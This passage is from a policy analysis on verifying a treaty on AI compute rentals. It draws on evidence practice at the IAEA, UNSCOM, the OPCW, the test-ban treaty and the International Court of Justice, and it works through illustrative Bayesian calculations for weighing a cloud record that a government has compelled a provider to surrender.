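| Workshops made model parts for a missile payload | Videos of three workshops and visits to two | The workshops existed, with the features the documents described |
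| Iran installed a chamber for explosives tests at the Parchin military site in 2000 | New satellite images, a visit and environmental samples | The images supported the presence of a large cylinder in 2000, but it was no longer in the building |
| Iran carried out a large explosives experiment "in the region of" Marivan | Fresh analysis | The agency corrected the location to a place called "Marivan" |
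| Iran worked on a neutron source to start a nuclear explosion | Fresh analysis | One indicator was weaker than the agency had thought |
| Uranium metal was missing from a laboratory, where inspectors measured 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg declared | Recalculation in 2014 | The difference was within the uncertainty of the accounts and measurements |

The late inspection at Parchin contradicted Iran's explanation of the site without proving the accusation. After the agency asked for access in February 2012, satellites recorded Iran demolishing five structures, scraping the ground and refitting the main building. Iran said it had always stored chemicals for explosives there, but the inspection samples contained none of the compounds that long-term storage would have left. The inspectors also found two particles of processed uranium, which they considered too few to indicate that anyone had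 used nuclear material there.

The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued later. None of this work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills, and the agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. The Board closed the matter that December. The findings were milder than the supplying states had feared and much worse than Iran had admitted, which suggests the agency had not simply adopted either side's account.

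Iran also accused the IAEA of exposing its scientists. The 2011 annex named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as the programme's head, and assassins killed him in November 2020. The annex cannot have revealed him, because the Security Council had already put him on a public sanctions list in 2007. But an accused state will still notice when people named by an international body are later harmed.

### Objections to information from third parties

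The IAEA's founding statute says members should give the agency any information they think would help it. Inspectors therefore have the authority to receive intelligence, and the dispute is over how they may use it.

The IAEA has rejected some of the evidence that states have given it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to record an agreement by Niger to sell Iraq uranium. Inspectors compared their form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and on 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that they were not authentic. The forgery concerned a commercial deal, as a false cloud contract would. Inspectors could detect it without visiting Iraq, but they needed genuine papers from Niger, and the agency had to be willing to contradict its most powerful member.

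Russia criticised the IAEA's November 2011 annex on Iran as politically motivated and said it contained little new. Yet Russia and China both voted that month for a Board resolution expressing deep concern about the unresolved questions. From 2012, Russia led objections to a wider inspection method that drew on all available information about a country, including intelligence. Its diplomats argued that governments could use the agency to give their own accusations international authority.

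China's votes have depended on more than the kind of evidence. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse, and Israel shared material from it with the IAEA. Inspectors eventually found processed uranium particles at three places that Iran had not declared. In June 2020, while Iran was still refusing access to two of them, China and Russia voted against a resolution calling on Iran to cooperate. By then the United States had left the nuclear deal and restored its sanctions, and China and Russia blamed it for the crisis. The samples taken later that year were strong evidence because Israel could not plausibly have controlled what inspectors swabbed inside Iran.

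This dispute also harmed the agency. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and China and Russia again voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after American strikes on its nuclear sites. Israel had prepared its attack before the vote, but Iranian officials accused the IAEA of giving it a pretext.

### When inspectors became a cover for spying

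The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War, depended on governments for intelligence. Its greatest success using that intelligence came from commercial records. After a tip from a foreign intelligence service, inspectors asked European suppliers how much growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, they had sold to Iraq. The suppliers had sold about 39 tonnes in 1988, although Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. Inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. Iraq first offered implausible explanations, then admitted in July 1995 that it had run a biological weapons programme.

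The suppliers had recorded the sales for their own business before any dispute arose, and Iraq could not alter their books, just as a Chinese developer could not alter a cloud provider's. But the inspectors could also visit Iraqi stores and count what was left.

UNSCOM then began to collect intelligence itself. According to a press report on the mailing list of CASI, a British campaign against the sanctions on Iraq, the inspector Scott Ritter went to Israel and proposed that its intelligence service supply radio scanners. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, approved their use in 1996. The inspectors wanted to listen to the Iraqi units that moved hidden weapons, but those units also guarded Saddam Hussein. Ekeus said he had warned Security Council members of this overlap in early 1997.

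The United States later took over the eavesdropping and also ran a second operation that it hid from UNSCOM. An American official told Barton Gellman of the Washington Post that the agencies did not want to depend on a multinational body for access to Iraqi military communications, so they did not tell Ekeus or his successor, Richard Butler. The second operation gathered information unrelated to UNSCOM's task, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

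Newspapers exposed the first operation in January 1999, a few weeks after American and British air strikes on Iraq. They reported that information collected through UNSCOM had helped Washington choose targets. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported American officials' claim that they had received intelligence only as a by-product of the inspections. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and its statement *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission* listed the army, the economy and the country's leaders among the targets of the spying. Iraq had obstructed inspectors and lied to them for years, but its accusation of spying was substantially right.

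UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq before the December strikes and never returned. Butler's departure on 30 June 1999 coincided with what *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic, 1999) called the commission's apparent demise. The spying was one of several reasons UNSCOM ended. Iraq was already refusing to cooperate, the Security Council was divided, and Russia and France had been pressing for a less intrusive system before the revelations.

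The Security Council created a successor in December 1999, with China, Russia, France and Malaysia abstaining. The new body's inspectors worked for the UN and were not on loan from governments. Its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that inspectors give none in return. Between November 2002 and March 2003 his teams visited several dozen places that intelligence agencies had suggested. They found something relevant at only a few, and no weapons of mass destruction at any.

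Blix also warned the Council against reading too much into incomplete accounts. In February 2003 he said that an Iraqi document left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for, and that nobody should conclude from this that the agent existed. American investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. A gap between chips delivered and chips reported deserves the same caution, because either a badly kept log or a hidden customer can cause it.

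### Chemical weapons in Syria

For a long time, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) determined whether chemical weapons had been used but did not say who had used them. In June 2018 its members voted to let it identify those responsible in Syria. Russia disputed this power, and that November Russia and China proposed that an expert group examine whether the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed it. The members rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, an article on a website about the Arab world, notes that nothing in the convention prevented the OPCW from attributing attacks and describes the proposal as an apparent delaying tactic.

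The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team decides whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that a particular party carried out an attack. This standard, which UN inquiries commonly use, requires enough reliable and consistent information to persuade a reasonable and careful person. That is less than a criminal court needs to convict. In its report on the attack in Douma in April 2018, which killed 43 people, the OPCW (2023) concluded that the Syrian air force was responsible. Investigators and several outside experts scrutinised the evidence, and the team tested a range of scenarios against it. Syria and Russia claimed that opponents of the government had staged the attack, and the team tested this too, but neither country supplied concrete evidence for it.

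Syria rejected the OPCW team's first report in 2020 "in form and content", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*. One critical statement to the OPCW's Executive Council treated "reasonable grounds" as an admission that the team could not reach an unequivocal conclusion. The cautious wording gave the accused side a new argument, but firmer wording would have overstated the evidence.

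After the Douma report, Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, complained that the OPCW often relied on open sources without data from the site, according to TASS's *OPCW's findings on Syria's Douma incident beyond any criticism*. Syria had refused to let the attribution team into the country, but a separate OPCW mission had visited Douma two weeks after the attack and taken samples, so the complaint was weak. It would be stronger against a cloud record that nobody had checked against the data centre.

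The OPCW also asked for the underlying material when Russia supplied the evidence. Russia and Syria alleged that rebels had used toxic chemicals in Aleppo in November 2018, and Russian specialists had collected information there. The OPCW was still asking for that information in 2020, according to McLeish's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*. A verification body could apply the same rule to records from Beijing and Washington, and wait for the original files before investigating either side's accusation further.

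Russia refused to cooperate with the team or help pay for it, according to Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons*. The OPCW lost much of its habit of deciding by consensus, but majority voting let it act, and in April 2021 its members suspended Syria's right to vote. In the North Korean oil committee, where China could block any finding, everyone had kept participating, but the committee reached no conclusion.

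### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the most precise written rules on a rival's evidence, but nobody has used them because the treaty is not in force. China and the United States have signed it but not ratified it. The treaty's monitoring network records earthquakes, sound waves and radioactive particles around the world, and every member may see the raw data.

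Members can also use "national technical means", such as their own satellites and sensors. Some governments opposed this during the negotiations because countries with better technology could use it selectively. FAS's *Article IV*, an official American commentary on the verification rules, explains that the United States insisted on allowing them. A request to inspect a suspected test site may therefore be based on information from the international network, technical information a state gathers itself, or both.

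The head of the treaty organisation must immediately ask the accused state for an explanation, and the state has 72 hours to reply. The 51-member Executive Council has 96 hours from receiving the request to decide whether to approve an inspection, which needs at least 30 votes. Some negotiators had wanted inspections to go ahead unless the Council stopped them, while others wanted to require a two-thirds majority in favour. The Council can penalise a state that makes a frivolous or abusive request, for example by charging it for the preparations.

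The organisation's staff supply data and analysis, but only governments may conclude that a state has broken the treaty. A cloud verification body with the same limit could report that a file and a declaration differed by 2,000 chips and leave any accusation to its members. This would protect the staff from some of the attacks the OPCW has faced, but a rival government could then choose the conclusion that suited it.

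China accepted the network more readily than foreign intelligence. Its negotiator, Sha Zukang, was dissatisfied that the treaty allowed national means to justify an inspection on equal terms with the network, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre. When it signed, China declared that it firmly opposed any abuse of verification rights that infringed its sovereignty, including through espionage or human intelligence (UN Treaty Collection, *Traité d'interdiction complète des essais nucléaires*). It has continued to build the network, and in October 2025 it began certifying two more seismic stations, according to Global Times (2025).

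The treaty's verification article does not mention espionage, but it protects states indirectly. It requires states to use their own means of verification in line with international law and respect for sovereignty, and to base inspection requests on technical information, which excludes a spy's report. Records that a cloud provider is compelled to hand over do not fit this distinction well, because they are neither sensor readings nor agents' reports. A treaty could accept records that providers file under a published duty and exclude those that intelligence agencies obtain in secret, for example under section 702. China would find it much harder to call the first kind espionage.

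In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The head of the test-ban treaty organisation said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that it could reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A much smaller test could have gone undetected, so the neutral monitoring data could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Nobody could demand an inspection because the treaty was not in force.

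### What judges do with partisan evidence

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, receives nearly all its evidence from the parties. It has no police force and seldom visits the place in dispute, so its rules mostly concern documents and witnesses. Those rules are therefore easier to apply to cloud records than the inspectors' practice is.

In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice gave particular weight to officials' statements that acknowledged facts unfavourable to their own government. It was cautious about ministers' testimony that helped their own side. David MacMichael, a former CIA analyst testifying for Nicaragua, conceded that arms had reached rebels in El Salvador from Nicaragua until early 1981. The judges relied on this concession because it hurt Nicaragua's case.

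The Court also held that many press reports derived from one source have no more value as evidence than that source. By the same reasoning, a ministry's figure copied from a provider's invoice would deserve no more weight than the invoice.

The International Court of Justice set out its approach more fully in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), a judgment on Uganda's military intervention. It was cautious about material that a party had prepared specially for the case or that came from a single source. It preferred evidence given at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge. A judge leading a Ugandan commission had questioned those involved under oath, and the Court also valued the commission's findings, partly because they were unfavourable to Uganda.

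A monthly billing log does well by these criteria because the provider makes it at the time and for its own purposes. A summary that the US Commerce Department wrote from that log after a dispute had begun would do badly. An admission also counts only if it hurts the party making it. An American provider that reports a Chinese customer may lose a contract, but the report may still serve its interest if it fears its own government more than it values the customer.

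The judges disagreed on how far the rule reaches. Uganda relied on news reports that Congo had filed with the Court, and the majority found them unconvincing. James Kateka argued in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* that the Court should have treated them as statements against Congo's interest. The majority's approach seems sounder, because a state does not vouch for everything it submits.

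An international court can rely on evidence that a state obtained unlawfully. In 1946 the British navy swept the Corfu Channel for mines without Albania's consent after explosions had damaged two of its ships. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still relied on the mines the navy had found. The United States could cite this judgment if China objected to how it had compelled a cloud provider to produce a record. China could reply that the Court had also ruled the sweep unlawful.

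The Court demands stronger proof of grave accusations than the OPCW does. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, it required "fully conclusive" evidence. The judges did not order Serbia to produce uncensored copies of defence-council minutes, and they drew no express conclusion against it for withholding them. A state that withheld a customer's name as a secret could therefore be treated as leniently, unless the treaty specified the consequences of refusal.

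Losing governments have not always obeyed. The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case before the final judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. Uganda accepted a $325 million award against it in 2022 and began to pay. The Court's evidence rules were similar in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

### The rules that recur

Several rules appear in the practice of more than one of these bodies. Some would apply to cloud records with little change, but others depend on an inspector being able to visit a site and find evidence there.

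| Rule | Where it appears | Does it depend on physical inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's evidence justifies an investigation but does not settle it | North Korea, Iran, the test ban | Yes, for the decisive step |
| Inspectors control their own samples from collection to analysis | Iran, the OPCW | Yes |
| The accused state sees the claim and has time to answer | Iran, the test ban | No |
| A second source must not derive from the first | Iran, the Court | No, but visits supplied the best examples |
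| Records made at the time outrank material prepared for the dispute | The Court | No |
| Admissions count for more than claims that help the speaker | The Court | No |
| Information goes from governments to inspectors and does not return | UNSCOM's successor | No |
| The body states its standard of proof and applies it to every side | The OPCW, the Court | No |

A rule letting the accused state reply to evidence works only if the supplying state cooperates. Iran could not test files that it could not copy, and its complaint would have been weaker if it had received them. A cloud treaty could make replying easier, since providers could show each customer its own entry.

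The standards of proof also suggest that the verification body should not require the same level of certainty at every stage. "Reasonable grounds" might be enough to question a provider or inspect a data centre. A public finding that a state had cheated would need something closer to the Court's standard, especially if sanctions might follow.

The physical checks will be much harder to replace. Nuclear material leaves traces that can survive years of cleaning, and inspectors found uranium particles at Iranian sites long after the work had ended. A rented chip keeps no comparable trace of its previous customer. If a Chinese developer used 3,000 H100s in Johor in March and returned them in April, an inspector who arrived in June could count the chips and test whether they worked, but could not tell from the chips who had used them. The inspector would have to rely on documents and staff, both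 of which the provider or its government could influence.

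## Deciding how much weight a compelled record deserves

Suppose the verification body exists and Washington sends it a file that an American cloud provider surrendered under subpoena. The file shows that a Chinese developer rented 3,000 H100s in Johor during a quarter for which China declared no rental there. China says it knows nothing about the contract. Other customers now use the chips, so a visit to the data centre would do little to settle whether the rental took place.

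The body could follow a fixed procedure: receive the record, check its origin, notify the accused state, hear its explanation, look for corroboration and publish a graded finding. No treaty prescribes this sequence, which combines the practices of nuclear and chemical inspectors with basic probability. The members could vote instead, but many would vote with their allies.

### Receiving the file and checking its origin

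The body must first decide whether to accept such files. The IAEA's Board long held that the agency should never use information about a state unless all other states could provide it, according to an interview published by PNNL. The Board made an exception for Iraq and changed its practice over North Korea. Few governments can compel a large cloud provider to hand over records, so the old rule would exclude most of the useful evidence. Without any rule, most files would come from Washington and concern Chinese companies.

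The body could accept files from any member on the same conditions. The supplying government would have to name the legal power it had used, list everyone who had handled the file, send the provider's original data rather than a summary, and agree that the accused state could see the rental entry. Some governments would refuse, and the body would lose some true leads as a result, including most of those from intelligence agencies.

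In a comparable delivery in 2024, Ukraine gave a visiting OPCW team a grenade shell and two soil samples that Ukraine had collected itself. According to OPCW (2025), the team confirmed that the dates, times, equipment and locations in the accompanying digital files matched Ukraine's paperwork, and that the chain of custody was unbroken. Two laboratories tested the samples separately, and both found the riot-control agent CS.

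With a cloud file, the body could compare the entry with any fingerprint the provider had lodged earlier and ask the provider whether the file was complete. Unrelated records can also help. IAEA (2014) describes comparing a state's reported depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, whose machines may contain the metal as shielding. The body could also check whether the Johor site had power in the quarter the file covers, since a forger might put the right number of chips in a hall that did not open until three months later.

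These checks establish where the file came from, but a genuine file can still name the wrong parent company. A secrecy order may also prevent the provider from answering. If the body spends months checking the file's origin, the provider may delete the logs the body needs next, so on the day the file arrives, the body should ask the provider to preserve them.

### What the accused state should see

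Information from other governments is a very small part of what the IAEA collects. The agency always follows up first with the state concerned, and it says this resolves most cases, though it gives no number. Yukiya Amano, then its director general, said the agency took no information "at face value", according to Crisis Group.

Early notice gives a guilty developer time to end the contract and coach its reseller, but if notice comes late, Chinese officials may learn of the accusation from a newspaper. With an American provider, the body can collect the evidence and give notice within a week, because the main evidence is in the provider's systems, where the developer cannot reach it. If the provider were Chinese and the accused state could order it to delete its logs, the body would need a copy before giving notice.

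Deciding whether to show China the file is harder. Iran could challenge only the form of documents it was not allowed to copy, and China would be in the same position if it saw only a summary. Governments usually withhold such material to protect their sources, but that reason is weak for a rental entry, because a developer that really rented the chips already has the contract and invoices. An innocent developer needs the site, chip model, dates and contract number to find the mistake.

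Other parts of the file need more protection. The evidence that a shell company belongs to a Chinese developer might come from a bank or a former employee. Disclosing it would endanger the employee and show the developer which connection to hide next time. If the provider has named the wrong customer, the entry would reveal another company's plans to a Chinese ministry.

The body could therefore show the entry, without prices, to the accused company and its national authority. An examiner acceptable to both sides could read the evidence of ownership and answer specific questions about it. Evidence the accused state had not seen could justify further inquiries but could not support the body's most serious finding. That would give Washington a reason to release more, but the body might never make that finding against a well-hidden shell company.

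### Hearing the explanation

A state may refuse to explain a record. Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA argued in its *Communication dated 5 March 2014* (2014) that the agency's access to open sources did not entitle it to demand information or access beyond Iran's safeguards agreement. A cloud treaty would need to set an explicit duty to answer, with a deadline, and say what the body may conclude from silence. Otherwise an accused state could keep asking for more proof, as China did over North Korean oil.

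An explanation is most useful when somebody can check it, and the OPCW already has a form for collecting explanations of this kind. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare how much of certain chemicals they have traded with each other, and the OPCW looks for export and import figures that do not match. Its *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) asks a state to explain a mismatch by choosing a cause from a list and entering the quantity it accounts for.

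On a similar form for the Johor rental, China might attribute 2,000 chips to a Singapore reseller's other customers and 600 to capacity that the developer reserved but never switched on, leaving 400 unexplained. The body could check the first two claims against contracts and usage data, and the argument would then be about the other 400.

Many of the causes the OPCW lists for mismatched declarations are mundane. Officials confuse kilograms with litres or tonnes, and "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in different years' declarations. Goods may pass through a free port without the government's knowledge. A state can also answer "not identified", meaning that it has checked its figures, found no error and cannot explain the difference.

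### How often honest declarations disagree

The chemical declarations indicate how common such differences are. The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), which says earlier years were similar. The 2023 figures come from the OPCW.

| Year of trade | Transfers above the declaration threshold | Transfers with a discrepancy | Share | States involved |
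|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

These discrepancies are too large to be rounding errors, because the OPCW counts one only when the difference exceeds the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for the least restricted group of chemicals. The totals don't show how many had an innocent cause, but it would be unreasonable to suspect 89 governments of diverting chemicals to weapons. OPCW inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in their 200 industrial inspections in 2024, although after 108 of them they recommended that states add information to their declarations.

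Governments' accounts can differ even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose three providers each rent 10 million TPP to the same Chinese developer, and the treaty requires reports only on rentals above 12 million. None of the providers reports, but China adds up the rentals and declares 30 million. The accounts then differ by 30 million TPP without any error or concealment. The OPCW's guidance describes the same problem among chemical traders.

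Agreeing on definitions does not by itself make states' declarations match. According to the World Trade Organization, the chemical treaty's members agreed in 2008 on what counted as an import or export in their declarations, partly to reduce the discrepancies. Fifteen years later, 70% of the larger transfers still did not match. But for the most tightly controlled chemicals, states also report each transfer individually, and both sides declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. A cloud treaty would cover only a small number of large rentals and could give each contract its own number, so its results might be closer to those for the most tightly controlled chemicals.

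If 70% of innocent cases and 90% of breaches produced a mismatch, finding one would raise the probability of a breach from 10% to only about 12%. The body should therefore give weight only to a mismatch that remains after the two sides have reconciled their figures.

### What one compelled record adds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports an accusation. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) defines it as the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis (here, the accusation) is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change anyone's mind. The body would express its initial suspicion as odds, then use Bayes' theorem to update them by multiplying them by the ratio.

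The following numbers are invented for illustration:

- Before the file arrives, the body thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer has an undeclared rental, which is odds of 1 to 9.
- If it has one, there is a 90% chance that Washington will produce a record like this.
- If it has none, there is a 2% chance that somebody will fabricate the record.
- If nobody fabricates it, there is a 5% chance that an honest error will produce it.

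The chance of a false record against an innocent developer is therefore 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.05), or 6.9%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.069, or about 13. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 13 gives 13 to 9, a probability of about 59%.

If the chance of fabrication is 20%, the chance of a false record rises to 24%. The ratio, which is how many times as likely the record is for a developer with undeclared rentals as for one without, falls to about 3.8. If 100 of every 1,000 developers have undeclared rentals, the record raises the probability that a developer has them from 10% to only just under 30%.

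| | 2% chance of fabrication | 20% chance of fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Records of real undeclared rentals | 90 | 90 |
| Fabricated records | 18 | 180 |
| Records produced by honest errors | 44 | 36 |
| Total | 152 | 306 |
| Share concerning real undeclared rentals | 59% | 29% |

The 2% is the chance that an innocent developer will face a fabricated record, not the chance that a given record is a fabrication. In the first column, 18 of the 152 records (12%) are fabrications. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, use the term "false positive fallacy" for confusing the two. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, warn that people easily mishandle probabilities even when they agree on them.

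### Why a clearer file does not help much

However clear a record is, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed one divided by the chance that an innocent developer would face a fabricated one. If that chance is 20%, the ratio is at most 5, even if every real rental produces a record and honest errors never happen. A ratio of 5 would raise a 10% prior probability of a rental to about 36%. If the chance of fabrication is 2%, the limit is 50, which would raise the same prior to about 85%.

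DNA evidence has the same limit. If a laboratory reports a one-in-a-billion chance of a coincidental match, but wrongly reports a match for one in 1,000 people whose DNA is different, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000, not a billion. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Presentation of DNA evidence* records a suggestion that match probabilities are irrelevant, or unfairly prejudicial, when they are far smaller than the chance of tampering or laboratory error.

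So the body gains little by asking Washington for a more detailed copy. If the chance of fabrication is 20%, reducing honest errors from 5% to 1% would raise the probability from just under 30% to about 33%. Reducing the chance of fabrication to 5% instead would raise it to about 51%. Reports and fingerprints sent directly from the provider to the verification body would therefore help more than extra detail.

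### When a second record helps

Suppose the developer rented the chips through a Malaysian reseller, and the Malaysian authorities obtained the reseller's books, which show the same rental. If those books also have a likelihood ratio of 13, and could not be false for the same reason as the American file, the body can multiply the ratios. In the 20% case, 3.8 × 13 is about 49, and the probability rises from just under 30% to just under 85%.

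The body would first have to rule out that the reseller had copied the developer's name from the American provider.

A second American company compelled by the same government would add far less. Assume that a government willing to fabricate one company's file would also fabricate the other's, and that honest errors at the two companies are unrelated. A real rental would produce both records 81% of the time. An innocent developer would face both about 20.2% of the time, almost always because of fabrication. The ratio is therefore 4 for two companies, compared with 3.8 for one, and the probability that the rental was real rises only to about 31%. An official who treated the companies as independent would calculate 61%. Even a dozen American companies could not raise the ratio above 5.

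This assumption may be too harsh. Falsifying two companies' files takes more people than falsifying one company's, and any of them might talk. If Washington could fabricate the second file in only half the cases in which it fabricated the first, the probability would rise to about 46%. A second American company's file therefore adds some weight, mainly because fabricating both would have been harder.

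Forensic laboratories face this problem when they repeat a test. Thompson and colleagues point out that two independent tests, each with a one in 100 chance of a false match, would both give one only once in 10,000 cases. But a second test cannot detect contamination that happened before the laboratory divided the sample, and it can repeat a mistake in interpretation. A Tulsa jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape in 1993 partly because a laboratory had mistaken a mixture of two people's DNA for one profile that matched his. Later tests at other points in the genome excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

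### Accurate records that mislead

A government can mislead the body without forging anything by sending it only the damaging records. Suppose Washington holds files on 40 Chinese customers, 36 of which agree with China's declarations. If it sends only the other four, every American file the body sees will contradict those declarations.

The body would also lose the information it needs to weigh those four. Suppose it investigates them and finds two real breaches and two provider mistakes. With all 40 files, it could calculate that providers were wrong about two of 38 innocent customers, or roughly 5%. With only four files, it would know that half were wrong but not how often providers make such mistakes.

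A government that searches many files for a suspicious one creates a similar problem. If Washington examines 200 Chinese customers, two of whom have undeclared rentals, then at the same illustrative rates and assuming no fabrication, it should find about two real breaches and ten honest errors. A file picked from those 12 would have only about a 15% chance of revealing a real breach, although it might look as convincing as one from an investigation that began with a tip. Thompson and colleagues give the same warning about police who find a suspect by searching a DNA database, where ignoring possible errors is especially dangerous if little else points to that person.

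A fixed schedule of quarterly reports would leave governments much less room to choose among records. According to the IAEA, some nuclear operators already submit "mailbox" declarations, which carry a time stamp, cannot be withdrawn and are open to random checks.

If reports came on a schedule, the lack of a record would also be evidence. On the first set of illustrative figures, a developer with an undeclared rental has a 10% chance of not appearing in the reports, and an innocent one has a 93% chance. A developer's absence from the reports would therefore lower the probability that it had an undeclared rental from 10% to about 1%. Without a schedule, its absence would be much weaker evidence, because Washington might have withheld the record. Regular reports could thus help China clear developers in a way that occasional American disclosures could not.

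Governments could still select evidence by withholding some rental records as secret, or by compelling extra records outside the schedule. The treaty could require a government that submits an extra record to send everything it holds on that customer for the same period, from every provider. The body could not easily tell whether the government had complied, so an extra record should count for less than a scheduled one.

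### Publishing a finding that governments will dispute

All these calculations rest on guesses. Nobody can measure how often the US government would fabricate a cloud record, and Chinese officials would choose a higher figure than American officials would. Even DNA experts, who can test laboratories with known samples, disagreed about error rates. Thompson and colleagues report estimates of the false-match rate ranging from one in 100 to one in 1,000. A verification body that announced a 59% probability of cheating would make a guess look like a measurement.

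But calculating with a range of estimates can show whether the disagreement matters. Suppose Washington puts the chance of fabrication at 0.1% and Beijing puts it at 50%, with the other illustrative figures unchanged. After one compelled record, Washington would calculate a 66% probability of an undeclared rental and Beijing 16%. Adding an independent record with a likelihood ratio of 13 would raise those figures to 96% and 71%. The governments would still disagree about American honesty, but both would calculate that a breach was more likely than not.

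The result also depends on the starting probability. If China argued for a 1% starting probability and a 20% chance of fabrication, the same two records would raise the probability to only about 33%, and the body would need another independent source to exceed 50%. The body could use the same starting figure for every state to avoid judging which governments are likely to cheat. The IAEA similarly says that its analysis of how a state could obtain nuclear material involves no judgement about the state's intentions.

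The IAEA has also used agreed numbers without claiming they are exact. Its inspection criteria set low, medium and high chances of detecting diverted material at 20%, 50% and 90%. These are targets for inspectors, not estimates of guilt, but they let inspectors plan their work the same way in different countries.

The body could publish a grade with its reasons and assumptions. The table, again only an illustration, uses a starting probability of 10% and a chance of fabrication ranging from 2% to 20%.

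| Grade | Test | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved difference | Below 50% across the range | An unreconciled mismatch: about 12% |
| Grounds for inquiry | Above 50% in only part of the range | One compelled record: 29% to 59% |
| Probable breach | Above 50% across the range | One independent record added: 84% to 95% |
| Established breach | Above 95% across the range, and the accused state has seen the evidence | A second independent record added: above 98% |

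Each grade could have its own consequence. Courts demand stronger proof for more serious findings, so only an established breach would justify a public accusation or the loss of treaty rights. Governments would still lobby to move a case across a boundary, and they would lobby harder over a compelled record at 59% than over one at 30%.

Even with the grades, a government could reject a finding, but it would have to say which assumption it disputed and what figure it preferred. If China insisted on a 50% chance of fabrication for files that Washington had compelled from Microsoft, Washington could ask the body to use the same figure for files that Beijing had compelled from Alibaba.
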